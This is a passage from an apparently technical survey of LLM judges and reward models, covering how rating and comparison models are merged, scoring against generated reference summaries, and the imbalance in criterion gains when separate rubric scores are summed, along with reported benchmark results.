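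They trained one copy of a base model on the ratings and another on the comparisons, then combined the two copies parameter by parameter:

merged parameter = α × rating model's parameter + (1 − α) × comparison model's parameter.

The final models use a variant of this average. The table compares merging with other kinds of training for two base models. The rating columns give the average Pearson correlation with GPT-4's ratings on three benchmarks, and the comparison columns give average accuracy on three sets of human preferences.

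| Training | Rating, Mistral 7B | Comparing, Mistral 7B | Rating, Mixtral 8x7B | Comparing, Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | 0.539 | 64.8% | 0.625 | 64.4% |
| Comparisons only | not tested | 72.6% | not tested | 75.4% |
| Both in one training run | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Merged | 0.624 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Training on both formats at once made the judges worse at rating than training on ratings alone. Merging made them better at both tasks. For Mistral, comparing improved by less than a point, while the gain in rating was large. (The paper gives two values for one of the merged Mistral model's three rating benchmarks. The lower one would reduce its average to 0.610, which is still the highest in the column.)

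Kim and colleagues checked whether averaging any two models would help. Merging two Mistral models both trained on ratings lowered the correlation from 0.539 to 0.517, so the benefit depends on mixing ratings with comparisons. The comparisons add no new preferences, because their winners follow from the original ratings. The benefit more likely comes from GPT-4's explanations of the differences, or from looking for differences at all.

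There is less evidence about human ratings, which only one benchmark included. On that benchmark, the merged models' ratings had correlations of 0.545 and 0.555 with people's, compared with 0.679 for GPT-4. The judges also received a reference answer when they rated. They give whole numbers from 1 to 5, so ties are common, and merging doesn't ensure that a judge's ratings agree with its comparisons.

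*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this last problem by having a model produce scores and a ranking in the same output. The model reads a principle, such as a preference for concise answers, along with a prompt and several responses. Reinforcement learning trains it to match reference judgments. The reward penalizes reversed pairs more when their reference scores are further apart, and gives partial credit for scores close to the reference. It also compares the average and spread of the scores with those of the reference, uses Kendall's correlation to compare the rankings, and favors scores consistent with the model's ranking.

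This directly trains the model to both rank and rate. But because the model processes all the responses to a prompt together, its score for one may depend on the others in the group. A mediocre response might get a 4 among bad ones and a 2 among excellent ones. Knowles described the same problem in human raters of translations.

### Rating by comparing with written examples

Another approach turns comparisons into scores by comparing every response with examples of known quality. Lawrence and colleagues had a language model write the worst and best possible summaries of an article, then fill in three levels between them. An LLM judge compares a new summary with each of the five examples and assigns probabilities to "Better", "Worse" and "Similar". The score is

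score = Σ i × [P(better than example i) − P(worse than example i)],

where i runs from 1 to 5. A summary that is certainly better than the first three examples, similar to the fourth and worse than the fifth scores 1 + 2 + 3 + 0 − 5 = 1.

The scores run from −15 to 15 and are unevenly spaced. Moving from just below the first example to just above it adds 2 points, while moving past the fifth adds 10. A single increasing curve could correct the uneven spacing.

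With Llama 3 as the judge, the method had an average Spearman correlation of 0.37 with human ratings on SummEval. Asking the same judge for a score gave 0.34, and a method that ranks summaries by comparing them with each other gave 0.36. On the stories in HANNA, the method reached 0.43, compared with 0.25 for direct scoring and 0.30 for ranking. The ranking method did better on a set of dialogues, with 0.49 against 0.46. Using more examples raised the SummEval correlation slightly, from 0.348 with two examples to 0.374 with five and 0.378 with nine.

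The method needs no human ratings, but it requires five new examples for each article and quality, and five comparisons for each summary. This is practical when many systems summarise the same articles, because the examples can be reused, but it takes much more work when every prompt is new.

Lawrence and colleagues wanted absolute scores that people could use with a threshold, but they measured only correlations within each article. The scores are comparable across articles only if the examples are. The "best possible" summary of a difficult article may be worse than the best summary of an easy one, in which case a new summary of the difficult article would score too high. The examples could thus create new prompt offsets. Having people rate a few examples for each kind of prompt would show how large these offsets are.

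### Adding up separate criteria

When people rate several qualities, developers can score each criterion separately and add up the results, so that every part of the total has a meaning. But the criteria may not contribute equally, even with equal weights. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) studies this problem. Its LLM judge scores each yes-or-no criterion as in *RLBFF*, by the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". The paper defines a criterion's gain as the average score of responses that satisfy it minus the average score of those that don't. If one criterion has a gain of 20 and another a gain of 2, satisfying the first adds ten times as much to the total.

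Rescaling each criterion so that all gains equal 1, the obvious remedy, can make rankings less accurate. Fan and colleagues rescaled the criteria using the correct labels, which developers wouldn't normally have, and counted how often the totals ranked a whole group of responses correctly by the number of criteria each satisfied. With Mistral 7B as the judge, rescaling lowered the share of perfectly ordered groups from 75.30% to 70.26% on one dataset and from 14.87% to 12.39% on another.

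Equalizing the gains fails because it also rescales the judge's errors. Suppose two criteria have gains of 20 and 2. Response A meets only the first, while response B meets neither but gets 3 extra points from an error on the second. The raw totals favor A by 20 − 3 = 17. After each criterion's score is divided by its gain, A's advantage is 20 / 20 = 1 and B's error is worth 3 / 2 = 1.5, so B wins. A small gain often means that the judge barely separates responses that meet the criterion from those that don't, and equalizing the gains gives more weight to that unreliable judgment.

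Unequal gains still cause mistakes when the worse response satisfies the high-gain criteria. On the first dataset, the raw totals ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when the gains favored the better response and 86.4% when they favored the worse one. Fan and colleagues therefore limit extreme scores instead of equalizing the gains. They divide the scores in a group into a low and a high cluster, take the median of each, and replace any score outside the range between the medians with the nearer median.

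This raised the shares of perfectly ordered groups to 77.22% and 16.11%. With a stronger judge, the shares rose from 84.89% to 85.37% and from 36.99% to 42.12%, though on a separate test set that judge did slightly better with raw totals. Language models trained with the method as their reward averaged 52.2 on a writing benchmark, compared with 45.8 for models trained with raw totals and 43.3 before training.

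A person's overall rating can differ from the number of criteria satisfied. In the experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, a network given each person's own answers to the eight specific questions, along with GPT-3.5's answers, predicted that person's satisfaction with a correlation of 0.72, so even accurate scores for every criterion would leave part of the overall rating unexplained.

Limiting the scores also makes the total less suitable as a rating, because the limits come from the other responses in the group. The same response can get a different total in a different group, even if the judge gives it the same scores.
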